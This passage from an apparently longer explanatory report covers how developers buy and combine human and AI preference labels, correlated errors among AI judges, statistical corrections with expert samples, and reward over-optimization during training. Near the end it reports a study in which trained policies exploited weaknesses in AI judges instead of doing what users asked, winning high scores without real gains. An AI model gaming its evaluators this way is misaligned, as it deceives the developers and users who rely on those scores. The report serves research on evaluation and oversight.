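| Human labels | 55% |

The randomly flipped labels helped in comparing methods but didn't improve the model. GPT-4's own labels produced about half the gain of human labels. The 5-point gap between them is roughly twice its standard error, so chance could account for some of it.

Random error is an unlikely cause of the gap. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of other GPT-4 labels about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels. This supports the part of Lambert's rule about AI labels having low noise. GPT-4's labels were more consistent but still produced a model that the crowd liked less, which suggests that they differed slightly but consistently from the crowd's preferences.

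The crowd judges also apparently came from the same pool of workers who supplied the training labels, so the model trained on those labels could have won by adapting to their tastes. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the human labels came from earlier projects at other companies, and human and AI labels tied. The studies also used different models and judges, so the shared pool can only be part of the explanation.

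One result casts doubt on the crowd workers' judgment. They gave a small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on their labels, a higher win rate than ChatGPT (55% against 53%). Dubois and colleagues did not believe that the small model was really better, because the workers favored longer answers and ChatGPT had been told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. The simulated annotators also favored longer answers, but they gave ChatGPT a much higher win rate than the version of the small model trained on simulated labels (61% against 47%). An expert would probably have agreed with the simulated annotators that ChatGPT was better.

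### Whether a stronger model should write the answers instead

AI labels usually come from a model much better than the one in training, and that model could also write answers for the weaker one to imitate. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that many reported gains from RLAIF arose because developers had overlooked this option.

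In popular training recipes, models first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 in a supervised stage. GPT-4, a stronger model, then compared outputs in the RLAIF stage. An improvement in the RLAIF stage might therefore come from the use of preference labels, or just from the fact that GPT-4 was used only in that stage.

Sharma and colleagues first reproduced the usual result. They fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of their prompts. For each remaining prompt, they had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from the fine-tuned model. They then trained the models on these choices with direct preference optimization, which improved win rates by more than 10 points for most models.

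For the control, the researchers dropped the preference stage and had GPT-4 write answers to all the prompts. Models that only imitated these answers did as well as the RLAIF models or better, whichever open model they started from. The result was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's preference labels after supervised training on GPT-4's answers brought little or no further benefit.

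A toy example in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile, and a weak model's around the 40th. Imitation moves the weak model close to the 80th. Preference training can only reinforce the better answers among those it compares, and if the weak model wrote them all, hardly any are near the 80th percentile. If the weak model sometimes writes answers above the 80th percentile, preference labels can make it better than the strong model.

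In these experiments, the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the preference labels and evaluated the results. Sharma and colleagues see this as an advantage for RLAIF, which trains a model to score well with that evaluator, so they find the success of plain imitation more surprising. But the arrangement may also have favored imitation. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators prefer outputs from their own underlying model, and a model that copies GPT-4's answers will sound like GPT-4. The experiments had no human judges, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

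The objection does not undermine the finding that human and AI labels tied, because Lee and colleagues started both policies from the same supervised model. But they did not test whether their small model would have improved as much by copying the large model's summaries. The objection does not apply to their result for helpful dialogue with direct scoring, where the judge was the same model they were training, so there was no stronger model to copy. Raters still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

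Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human labels. People paid to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, so their comparisons add something their writing lacks. The effort involved also differs, because a language model has to read two long answers to compare them, which can take more computation than writing one.

The benefit of AI labels also depends on the model being trained. Sharma and colleagues found that Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% when trained on comparisons of its own answers and 68.5% when trained on comparisons of Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% with its own comparisons and 47.6% with Mistral's. Because the better comparisons hardly helped the weaker model, a gain reported for AI labels may not appear with a different starting model.

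### Combining human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues combined the labels in the simplest way, by training one reward model on both the human and AI labels for the same pairs of summaries. The resulting policy beat the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test, and the difference was not significant.

Dividing the work between people and AI worked better in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project from the company Skywork AI that trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs. The pairs came from public datasets, and many had unreliable labels, so people guided AI judges in sorting the good labels from the bad.

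In each round, annotators checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. The researchers tested the current reward model on this set and retrieved unchecked pairs similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. For each checked pair, they retrieved eight similar pairs if the model gave the correct choice a probability p of 0.5 or less. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is three pairs when p is 0.7. A group of AI judges then labeled the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the results sorted the remaining millions of pairs, and AI judges settled some of the conflicts.

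Liu and colleagues measured what people contributed by comparing results with and without them. In the first round, filtering pairs with AI judges alone raised the average score on reward-model benchmarks by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Over eight rounds, the score reached 83 with human guidance and about 74 without it. The researchers could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time on so many pairs, and better judges than the ones they used may need less guidance.

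The human contribution depended heavily on how the annotators worked. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had AI-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain improved it by 1.1 points, and those who followed the full protocol improved it by 3.2. The full protocol required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and use a language model to run code, but they still made the final judgment. Differences between the three groups of pairs could account for up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may not be a real improvement.

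Agreement rates tell a similar story. The researchers relabeled their human-checked pairs in several ways and compared the new labels with the originals.

| Source of the new labels | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

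Because the originals came from people who had used AI tools under the protocol, they favor the combined methods. The gap between people and AI judges was still twice as wide on subjective questions as on objective ones, so unaided people seem most useful for questions with no fact to look up.

These annotators were a group of fewer than 20 trained people, including some of the authors, rather than an anonymous crowd, but they were not subject experts. Liu and colleagues found that only a specialist could judge some answers, and for those they considered AI models with search and other tools the only practical alternative to paying experts.

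The gain extends to questions with checkable answers. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of problems in mathematics, programming and science, the main 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 83.4, against 64.4 for an earlier reward model almost nine times its size. Policies trained with the new reward model also improved on conversation benchmarks, but AI judges score those benchmarks, so the improvement is weak evidence of what an expert would think.

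### Crowd workers who use language models

Someone who pays for human labels today may receive AI labels without knowing it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models for a summary-writing task. The share may be quite different for preference labels, where a worker only has to click, and it may have changed since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic collected the human labels in Lee and colleagues' experiment before ChatGPT existed, so those labels do not have this problem and may differ from crowd labels bought today.

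Labels that crowd workers secretly get from an AI model are worse than labels from an AI judge that the developer runs. The developer doesn't know which model the worker used, can't swap the order of the outputs or improve the prompt, and still pays human rates. Workers who consult the same model will also share its errors.

Software that detects AI-written text can't help, because a click contains no text. High agreement between workers is not reassuring either, since workers who copy from the same model agree almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues propose a test that looks for agreement beyond what a language model could supply. The requester has a language model answer the questions too, then groups together the questions to which it gave the same answer. Within each group, a worker's score is

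score = agreement with another worker on the same question − agreement between their answers to different questions

Suppose the model prefers the first output on 100 pairs. Two workers who copy it always choose the first output, so their answers match 100% of the time both on the same pair and across different pairs, and they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two careful workers might each choose the first output on 70 of the 100 pairs and agree with each other on 80. Their answers to different pairs would match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so they would score 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. Their extra agreement must come from something in the outputs that the model's answer did not capture.

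On two sets of subjective labels, Zhang and colleagues found this extra agreement in human answers when the requester and the workers used the same model. They simulated the cheating. The test is suited to catching workers who copy some answers and do the rest honestly, but it may miss those who form their own opinion and then adjust it to match the model's. Two workers who honestly share a human misconception would also pass, so the test can't replace a comparison with experts.

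### When to use each source

AI labels are a sensible first choice when the prompt contains everything the AI judge needs and a pilot shows that the judge agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. A developer with access to a much stronger model should first try fine-tuning on that model's answers, then measure whether preference labels add anything. The labels are more likely to help once the model being trained sometimes writes better answers than the stronger model. If the developer is also comparing several models, the judge should not be related to any of them.

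Crowd labels make more sense when the goal is to match ordinary people's taste, as it might be for a recipe app or a popular novel. They are also worth trying where AI judges do little better than guessing, as most did on creative writing. In both cases the developer needs workers who read the material themselves. A small group of known workers, with paid training and regular checks, is safer than a large anonymous one. The developer should tell workers clearly whether they may use AI tools and for what.

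Many projects will do best if people carefully check a modest number of labels and AI judges supply the rest. The checked labels can serve as examples in the judges' prompts and as a test of their work. The Skywork results suggest funding search tools, guidelines and more time per label before hiring more annotators.

Neither crowd labels nor AI labels are enough to judge medical or legal accuracy without experts. AI judges tend to side with crowd workers over experts, so when a crowd and an AI judge agree, they may share a mistake. Clinicians or lawyers should therefore do the checking, even if the checked set is small.

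If the pilot doesn't settle the choice, the developer can label the same few thousand pairs both ways, train a small model on each set, and ask experts to compare the outputs without knowing which is which. Crowd workers are a poor substitute for experts in this test, especially if they supplied one of the sets of labels.

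## Working out how many labels to buy and at what price

The number of labels to buy depends on how often raters are wrong, what their labels cost, and whether they make the same mistakes. Extra crowd labels can make up for lower accuracy if the mistakes are random, and a short calculation gives the number needed. That calculation fails when raters share mistakes, and some of the money should then go to experts even if their labels look overpriced.

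### The exchange rate when errors are random

Suppose each rater chooses the wrong output with probability e, independently of other raters and regardless of which output is better. Take pairs in which only one output cites a source, and let p be the share of pairs in which that output really is better. Raters choose it when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong:

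observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting one half from each side gives

observed share − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

A reward model learns the value of citing a source from how far the observed share is from one half. Random errors at rate e shrink that distance by a factor of (1 − 2e), but the standard error stays at about 0.5/√n for n labels when the share is near one half. To make up for the weaker signal, n has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)².

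If the output with a source is better in 55% of pairs, a perfect rater needs 384 labels to bring the 95% margin of error down to the 5-point gap. Experts who are wrong 15% of the time see a gap of only 3.5 points and need 784 labels. Crowd workers who are wrong 30% of the time see a gap of 2 points and need 2,401. One expert label is therefore worth about three crowd labels:

crowd labels per expert label = [(1 − 2e_expert) / (1 − 2e_crowd)]² = (0.70 / 0.40)² = 3.1

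On these figures, crowd labels are the better buy if one expert label costs more than about three crowd labels. The same rule holds approximately for a whole reward model when no single feature decides most pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun show that fitting a reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features, so each feature's weight depends on a signal of this kind.

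The exchange rate is very sensitive to the crowd's accuracy. If crowd workers are right 79% of the time and experts 84%, as in the pilot calculation earlier, an expert label is worth only about 1.4 crowd labels. If crowd workers are right 60% of the time and experts 85%, it is worth 12. A small pilot can't estimate the rate precisely. For example, a crowd worker who is right 70% of the time and an expert who is right 85% of the time agree on 64% of pairs. If the pilot measures that agreement on 100 pairs, the margin of error is wide enough that the exchange rate could be anywhere from about 1 to almost 30. With 400 pairs, the range is still about 1.7 to 7.

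The calculation also assumes that each label goes to a new pair. A majority of five crowd workers on the same pair is right 84% of the time, so it takes about five crowd labels to match one expert. For training, it is more efficient to spread those labels over five pairs, because by the formula above they then carry about 1.8 times as much information as one majority vote of five. Repeated labels are still useful in a pilot for checking whether raters make the same mistakes.

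### What shared errors do to a majority vote

Now suppose crowd workers are still right 70% of the time on average, but on 15% of pairs most of them share a misconception and each is right only 30% of the time. On the other 85% of pairs, each must then be right about 77% of the time. The table compares majority votes in the two cases.

| Crowd workers per pair | Majority right, random errors | Majority right, shared errors on 15% of pairs |
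|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% |
| 11 | 92% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

When workers share errors, extra votes lower accuracy on the problem pairs. A single worker is right on 30% of them, a majority of five on 16%, and a majority of eleven on 8%. Overall accuracy still rises because extra votes help on the other pairs, but it can never pass 85%.

Buying one label on each of many pairs doesn't solve the problem either. The exchange rate is based on the assumption that every crowd label is at least slightly more likely to favor the better output, but on the problem pairs 70% of the labels favor the worse one.

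### Why more AI judges add little

The same problem limits panels of AI judges. Statisticians summarize it with the number of effective votes, meaning how many independent raters would give an average equally free of random variation:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ. In the example of the shared misconception, ρ is only 0.13.

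The correlations measured for AI judges are higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

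The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. A majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer can't know which judge is best without some trusted labels, so a panel may still be safer than choosing one judge at random.

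Kohli also reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the three datasets. That comparison favors people, because whatever answer most of them chose counted as correct, even if it was wrong.

Stronger judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, which was worse than the individual judges' average of 71%.

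Using models from different companies did not help much. On RewardBench, the average correlation between frontier models' errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open models was much lower (0.07), and a panel of six frontier and five small models had 3.8 effective votes. But the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier judges from different companies, because the small models were often wrong.

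Shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each vote on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same pair are not independent when the judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues took repeated samples from one part of RewardBench and compared a test that treats each vote as a separate observation with one that counts each pair once. In 28% of samples, only the first test found a significant difference. The figure was 22% for factual questions and at most 2% for mathematics. Developers should therefore base the margin of error on the number of pairs.

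Better ways of combining votes may recover some of the loss. Kohli found that standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, and concluded that the aggregation method is not the bottleneck. But those methods give each judge a weight and assume that errors are independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop that assumption. Their method comes from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighboring atoms in a magnet line up:

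P(votes | correct label) ∝ exp(Σ h_j v_j + Σ w_jk v_j v_k)

Judge j's vote v_j is 0 or 1, h_j is that judge's own tendency to vote 1, and w_jk is the extra tendency of judges j and k to vote 1 together. The sum runs over all pairs of judges. Both tendencies can depend on the correct label. The method estimates them from the votes alone, then calculates which label is more likely, counting two judges who nearly always vote together as little more than one.

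With six judges, this raised accuracy from a simple majority vote's 80% to 90% on whether a passage answers a question, from 69% to 79% on toxic comments, and from 60% to 68% on whether a news summary contains false statements. These gains are indirect evidence that the judges' errors were related. They cast doubt on the claim that aggregation can't help, though they don't contradict Kohli's results, which cover different tasks and simpler methods. The method used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task to estimate the tendencies, and it can't correct an error that all the judges share.

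A bias that nearly all AI judges share can persist even when they often disagree. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Seven of the eight AI judges preferred the advertisement at the end whether or not it carried a "sponsored" label, while people preferred it there only with the label. The judges agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.4). A majority vote of all eight predicted people's choices less well than one small model that Ai and colleagues had trained on other human judgments from the project. For this task, paying for human labels and training one judge on them worked better than using eight AI judges.

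### Correcting cheap labels with a small expert sample

When most raters make the same error, expert labels on a random sample can show how much it distorts the overall result, which cheap labels alone can't do. For example, an AI judge may choose longer answers because it is biased toward length or because those answers are better, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate the two. To tell them apart, developers need either some trusted labels or comparisons that vary presentation separately from quality.

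Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple way to use the trusted labels. Suppose a developer wants to know a new model's win rate over an old one. Each label is 1 if the rater prefers the new model and 0 otherwise. Cheap raters label a large set of N prompts, and both experts and cheap raters label a separate random sample of n prompts. The estimate is

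win rate = cheap average on N prompts + average of (expert label − cheap label) on n prompts

The first term is precise but possibly biased, and the second estimates and removes the bias. For example, cheap raters might prefer the new model on 66% of 10,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, they prefer it 68% of the time, while experts prefer it 60%. The corrected win rate is 66% − (68% − 60%) = 58%.

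If the cheap labels are poor, this correction can be less precise than using the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves that problem with an adjustable weight λ:

win rate = expert average on n prompts + λ × (cheap average on N prompts − cheap average on n prompts)

In the example, cheap raters liked the new model slightly more on the experts' prompts than on the other 10,000, which suggests that the experts happened to get prompts that suited the new model. The formula therefore lowers the experts' 60%. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the cheap labels. The best λ depends on how closely the cheap and expert labels are related. If they agree on 80% of the 400 prompts, the best λ is about 0.58.

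| Estimate | Win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels alone | 66% | ±0.9 points |
| Expert labels alone | 60% | ±4.8 points |
| Original correction | 58% | ±4.4 points |
| Correction with the best λ | 59% | ±4.0 points |

The estimate from cheap labels alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is probably wrong by several points. The corrected estimates are valid only if the experts label a random sample of the same kind of prompt. If experts see only the hard cases, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

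This method corrects an average but leaves the errors in individual cheap labels. In principle it could also correct the training of a reward model, since Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to logistic regression. But a language model represents each output with thousands of numbers (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama), and a few hundred expert labels are far too few to correct the weight on each one. It is more realistic to correct the weights on a few features identified in a pilot, such as length.

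### How many expert labels this can save

In the example, the correction makes 400 expert labels as useful as about 590. Adding more cheap labels would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit. Even with unlimited cheap labels, one expert label can do the work of at most

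1 / (1 − ρ²)

expert labels, where ρ is now the correlation between the cheap and expert labels. No other unbiased method can do better with random samples of yes-or-no labels, unless it also models how the labels depend on the prompt.

Their main result is that cheap labels can save at most half of the expert labels when the judge is no better than the model it assesses. If the judge agrees with the correct score at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, which limits the saving.

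A small example shows why such a judge is so limited. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 88 of the answers correctly, so the judge makes 12 mistakes and the model makes 10. If the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, its 12 mistakes are all false alarms. If it misses 3, it catches 7 and raises 9 false alarms. However many it misses, its false alarms outnumber the failures it catches. Even if it catches all 10, ρ² is only 0.39, and an expert label combined with the judge's grades is as informative as 1.65 expert labels alone.

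Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to crowd workers. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself, or when a strong judge assesses a much weaker model. In their tests with models from 2024, yes-or-no labels from AI judges more than halved the need for expert labels only when leading models assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The condition behind the factor of two often fails for win rates, because a judge can agree with experts 80% of the time while the new model wins only 60% of comparisons. Even so, the savings are small at ordinary agreement rates. If cheap raters and experts each prefer each model half the time, ρ equals 2A − 1, where A is the rate at which the two groups agree. The share of expert labels saved is then at most (2A − 1)², which is 16% at 70% agreement and 36% at 80%. Saving half would require cheap raters to agree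 with an expert about 85% of the time, which is more often than experts agreed with each other in most of the studies discussed earlier.

These limits apply to measuring a model's quality, not to how many expert labels a developer needs for training. A model can learn a great deal from cheap labels as long as their errors are mostly random.

### A budget of $10,000

The prices in this budget are assumptions, which a developer should replace with real quotes. A crowd label costs $1, Lambert's rough figure for a human preference label. An expert label costs $10, which buys five minutes of a specialist's time at $120 an hour. Expert prices vary widely, though. The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' project reportedly earned about $24 an hour, which would bring the cost of five minutes down to $2. With random errors and the accuracies used above, expert labels are a better buy than crowd labels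 at $2 each but a worse one at $10.

Suppose 15% of the answer pairs used to train a medical chatbot are about doses, and crowd workers label 30% of those pairs correctly and 77% of the others. Experts label 85% of both kinds correctly. The table shows the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones. A negative number means that, on balance, training teaches the model to prefer worse answers.

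| How the $10,000 is spent | Other questions | Dose questions |
|---|---|---|
| All crowd: 10,000 labels | +4,600 | −600 |
| All expert: 1,000 labels | +595 | +105 |
| Mixed at random: 5,000 crowd and 500 expert labels | +2,600 | −250 |
| Mixed by subject: a pilot, then 4,500 crowd labels on other questions and 300 expert labels on doses | +2,435 | +210 |

The all-crowd budget would be the best choice if not for the dose problem. Adding expert labels to the pool doesn't do enough to correct that problem, because ten crowd workers outvote each expert. Dividing the questions by subject gives better results than the all-expert budget in both columns, even after spending $2,500 on a pilot in which two experts and five crowd workers label each of 100 pairs. The crowd's majority in that pilot would contradict an individual expert on about 74% of dose questions and 21% of the others.

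This plan works only if the developer can recognize the problem questions in advance. If the shared errors are scattered across many subjects, the developer cannot easily send the right pairs to experts, and the all-expert budget is safer. The plan also requires giving crowd workers no dose questions, because otherwise their labels will outnumber the experts'.

Largely the same principle applies to AI labels, but the budget changes. At an assumed one cent each, 4,500 labels cost $45 instead of $4,500. If an AI judge is as accurate as the crowd on ordinary questions, the developer can spend the savings on about 445 more expert labels on doses, raising the total from 300 to 745. Most of the budget can then go to finding and correcting errors that the cheap labels share.

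### The cost of an error that nobody catches

The price of a label leaves out what happens when a wrong one teaches the model to give harmful advice. To keep all 8,500 crowd labels on ordinary questions and add the pilot and 300 expert labels on doses, the developer would need $14,000, or $4,000 more than the all-crowd budget. The extra money is well spent if

harmful answers prevented × average cost of each > $4,000

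If the expert labels prevent 50 harmful answers over the life of the model, they save more than they cost when each of those answers would have cost more than $80. Nobody knows in advance how many answers the labels will prevent, so it is more useful to calculate how many they would have to prevent to cover the $4,000 expense. A wrong dose that leads to an emergency visit might cost $2,000, before counting the harm to the patient, so preventing two would be enough. A bad answer from a recipe app might cost a $2 refund, so the labels would have to prevent 2,000 of them.

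## Deciding how long to train on a cheap signal

A pilot measures agreement only on the starting model's outputs. Training makes whatever the raters like more common, including answers they like for bad reasons, so the pilot's agreement rate applies less and less as training goes on. A developer therefore has to decide when to stop and what to check along the way.

### Why agreement falls during training

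In the earlier example, cheap raters agree with experts on 77% of ordinary pairs but always prefer an answer with a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong dose. If 1% of the starting model's answers contain such a mistake, it determines the raters' choice in about 2% of pairs, too few to notice in a pilot.

Now suppose that a reward model trained on these raters' labels scores the dangerous answers one point above the rest. The policy that gets the most reward after the distance penalty multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), so the share of dangerous answers becomes

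new share = 0.01 × e^(1/β) / (0.01 × e^(1/β) + 0.99)

With β at 0.2, the share of dangerous answers rises from 1% to 60%. Exactly one answer is then dangerous in 48% of pairs, and the raters' agreement with experts falls to 40%. The raters judge as they did in the pilot, but the policy now produces many more of the answers they misjudge.

With β at 0.1, nearly every answer is dangerous, yet agreement on pairs of new outputs returns to about 76%, because both answers in a pair usually contain the mistake. Repeating the pilot only on outputs from late in training would therefore not reveal the problem, so some pairs should compare a new output with one from the starting model.

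Random errors in the score do less harm than systematic ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, outputs that score 2 points above average are, on average, 1 point better than average in true quality. Quality then rises more slowly than the score during training, but it keeps rising. For quality to fall, the score must contain some other kind of error. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the labeled data, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

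### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this decline using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges, because the experiment needed too many labels to collect from people. The large model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized policies against the smaller models' scores and had the large model score the results. The large model's scores, which counted as true quality, rose at first and later fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

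The researchers described the curve in terms of how far the policy had moved from the starting model. They measured this by the KL divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)] over the policy's outputs, in units called nats. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the formula for reinforcement learning is

true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. This β is different from the β in the penalty. A slightly different formula, d(α − βd), fits best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

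Suppose α is 0.45 and β is 0.15. These values are invented, but the last column would be the same for any others.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | True reward | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.66 | 60% |
| 3.7 | 14 | 0.94 | 85% |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.11 | 100% |
| 14.8 | 218 | 0.68 | 61% |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 | 0% |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. In the runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Reaching half the peak distance therefore takes about half as many steps as reaching the peak.

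Since the training score doesn't show where the peak is, it is better to stop too early than too late. A developer who stops halfway to the peak gives up 15% of the possible gain, while one who trains twice as long as needed gives up 39%. Early gains are also safer because early outputs resemble those in the pilot, so the agreement measured there still roughly applies. The first row of the table is the least reliable, because Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds very near the start of training.

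Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, β fell as they grew, while α stayed about the same. In the example, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 245 and raises the true reward at the peak from 1.1 to 1.9. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as many labels helped substantially, but four passes over the same labels did no better than one. A larger policy did not bring the peak noticeably closer.

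Direct preference optimization and similar methods, which use no separate reward model, produce the same kind of curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits their win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

Training on cheap labels is probably riskier than these curves suggest. In the OpenAI experiment the labels were correct by definition, so quality fell only because the small reward models copied them imperfectly. When a crowd of labelers shares a misconception, quality also falls because the labels themselves are wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second source of decline.

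### How far a given number of labels can take a model

The 2022 work had no clear formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve, they prove that no method can gain more than

maximum gain = σ√(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of labels, σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. The smaller of the two terms in brackets sets the limit. If p is 0.01, then 10,000 labels support about 5.3 nats, and moving further from the starting model cannot raise the maximum. Ten times as many labels support 7.6 nats and raise the maximum gain by only 20%.

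Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth, and the pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They did not use reinforcement learning, which moves a policy many more nats for the same improvement, so 5.3 nats is not a stopping point for an ordinary training run. The theory gives a reason not to expect a modest increase in labels to allow much longer training, but it assumes that labeling errors are random, so it doesn't apply to labels with shared errors.

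### Judges with similar agreement and different results

If agreement with a better judge predicted how reliable a cheap judge would stay during training, a pilot would be enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, tested whether it does in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scored outputs. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the judges that reasoned had learned to do so by imitating the reference judge's reasoning.

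The researchers then used the small judges to train three language models (the policies) with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and used the reference to score their answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference before policy training (100 is perfect) and the policies' results.

| Small judge | Agreement with the reference | Policies' scores from the reference |
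|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | Fell in a similar way |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the reference's examples | 86.0 | Fell in a similar way |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the reference | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the reference | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

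A judge's agreement with the reference did not predict how well its policies would do. The largest judge without reasoning agreed slightly more often than the smallest reasoning judge in the table, yet the reference's scores for its policies fell. Most policies trained by judges without reasoning eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge. Larger judges raised the peak in the reference's scores and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. The rubrics did not prevent it either, but a model wrote them, so this result may not apply to criteria written by physicians.

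The reasoning judges' success is hard to accept as a gain in quality. Scores from the reference rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it consistently exploited weaknesses in AI judges instead of doing what users had asked. Adding a warning about this pattern to the reference's instructions did not solve the problem.

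The same outputs did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge. On creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored about 90%, ahead of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85%. Policies from the other two starting models scored lower. Both judges came from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model lacks. Still, a developer who had relied on either judge would have reported a large improvement.

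The small reasoning judges may have imitated the reference closely enough to acquire its weaknesses, so that a policy trained to score well with them also scored well with the reference. The experiment cannot confirm this. The reference was a model, and no human expert compared the policies' outputs, so none of the gains has expert support. A sudden rise in the score after a long period of slow improvement is a good reason to have people read the outputs before training continues.

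### Human raters with too little time

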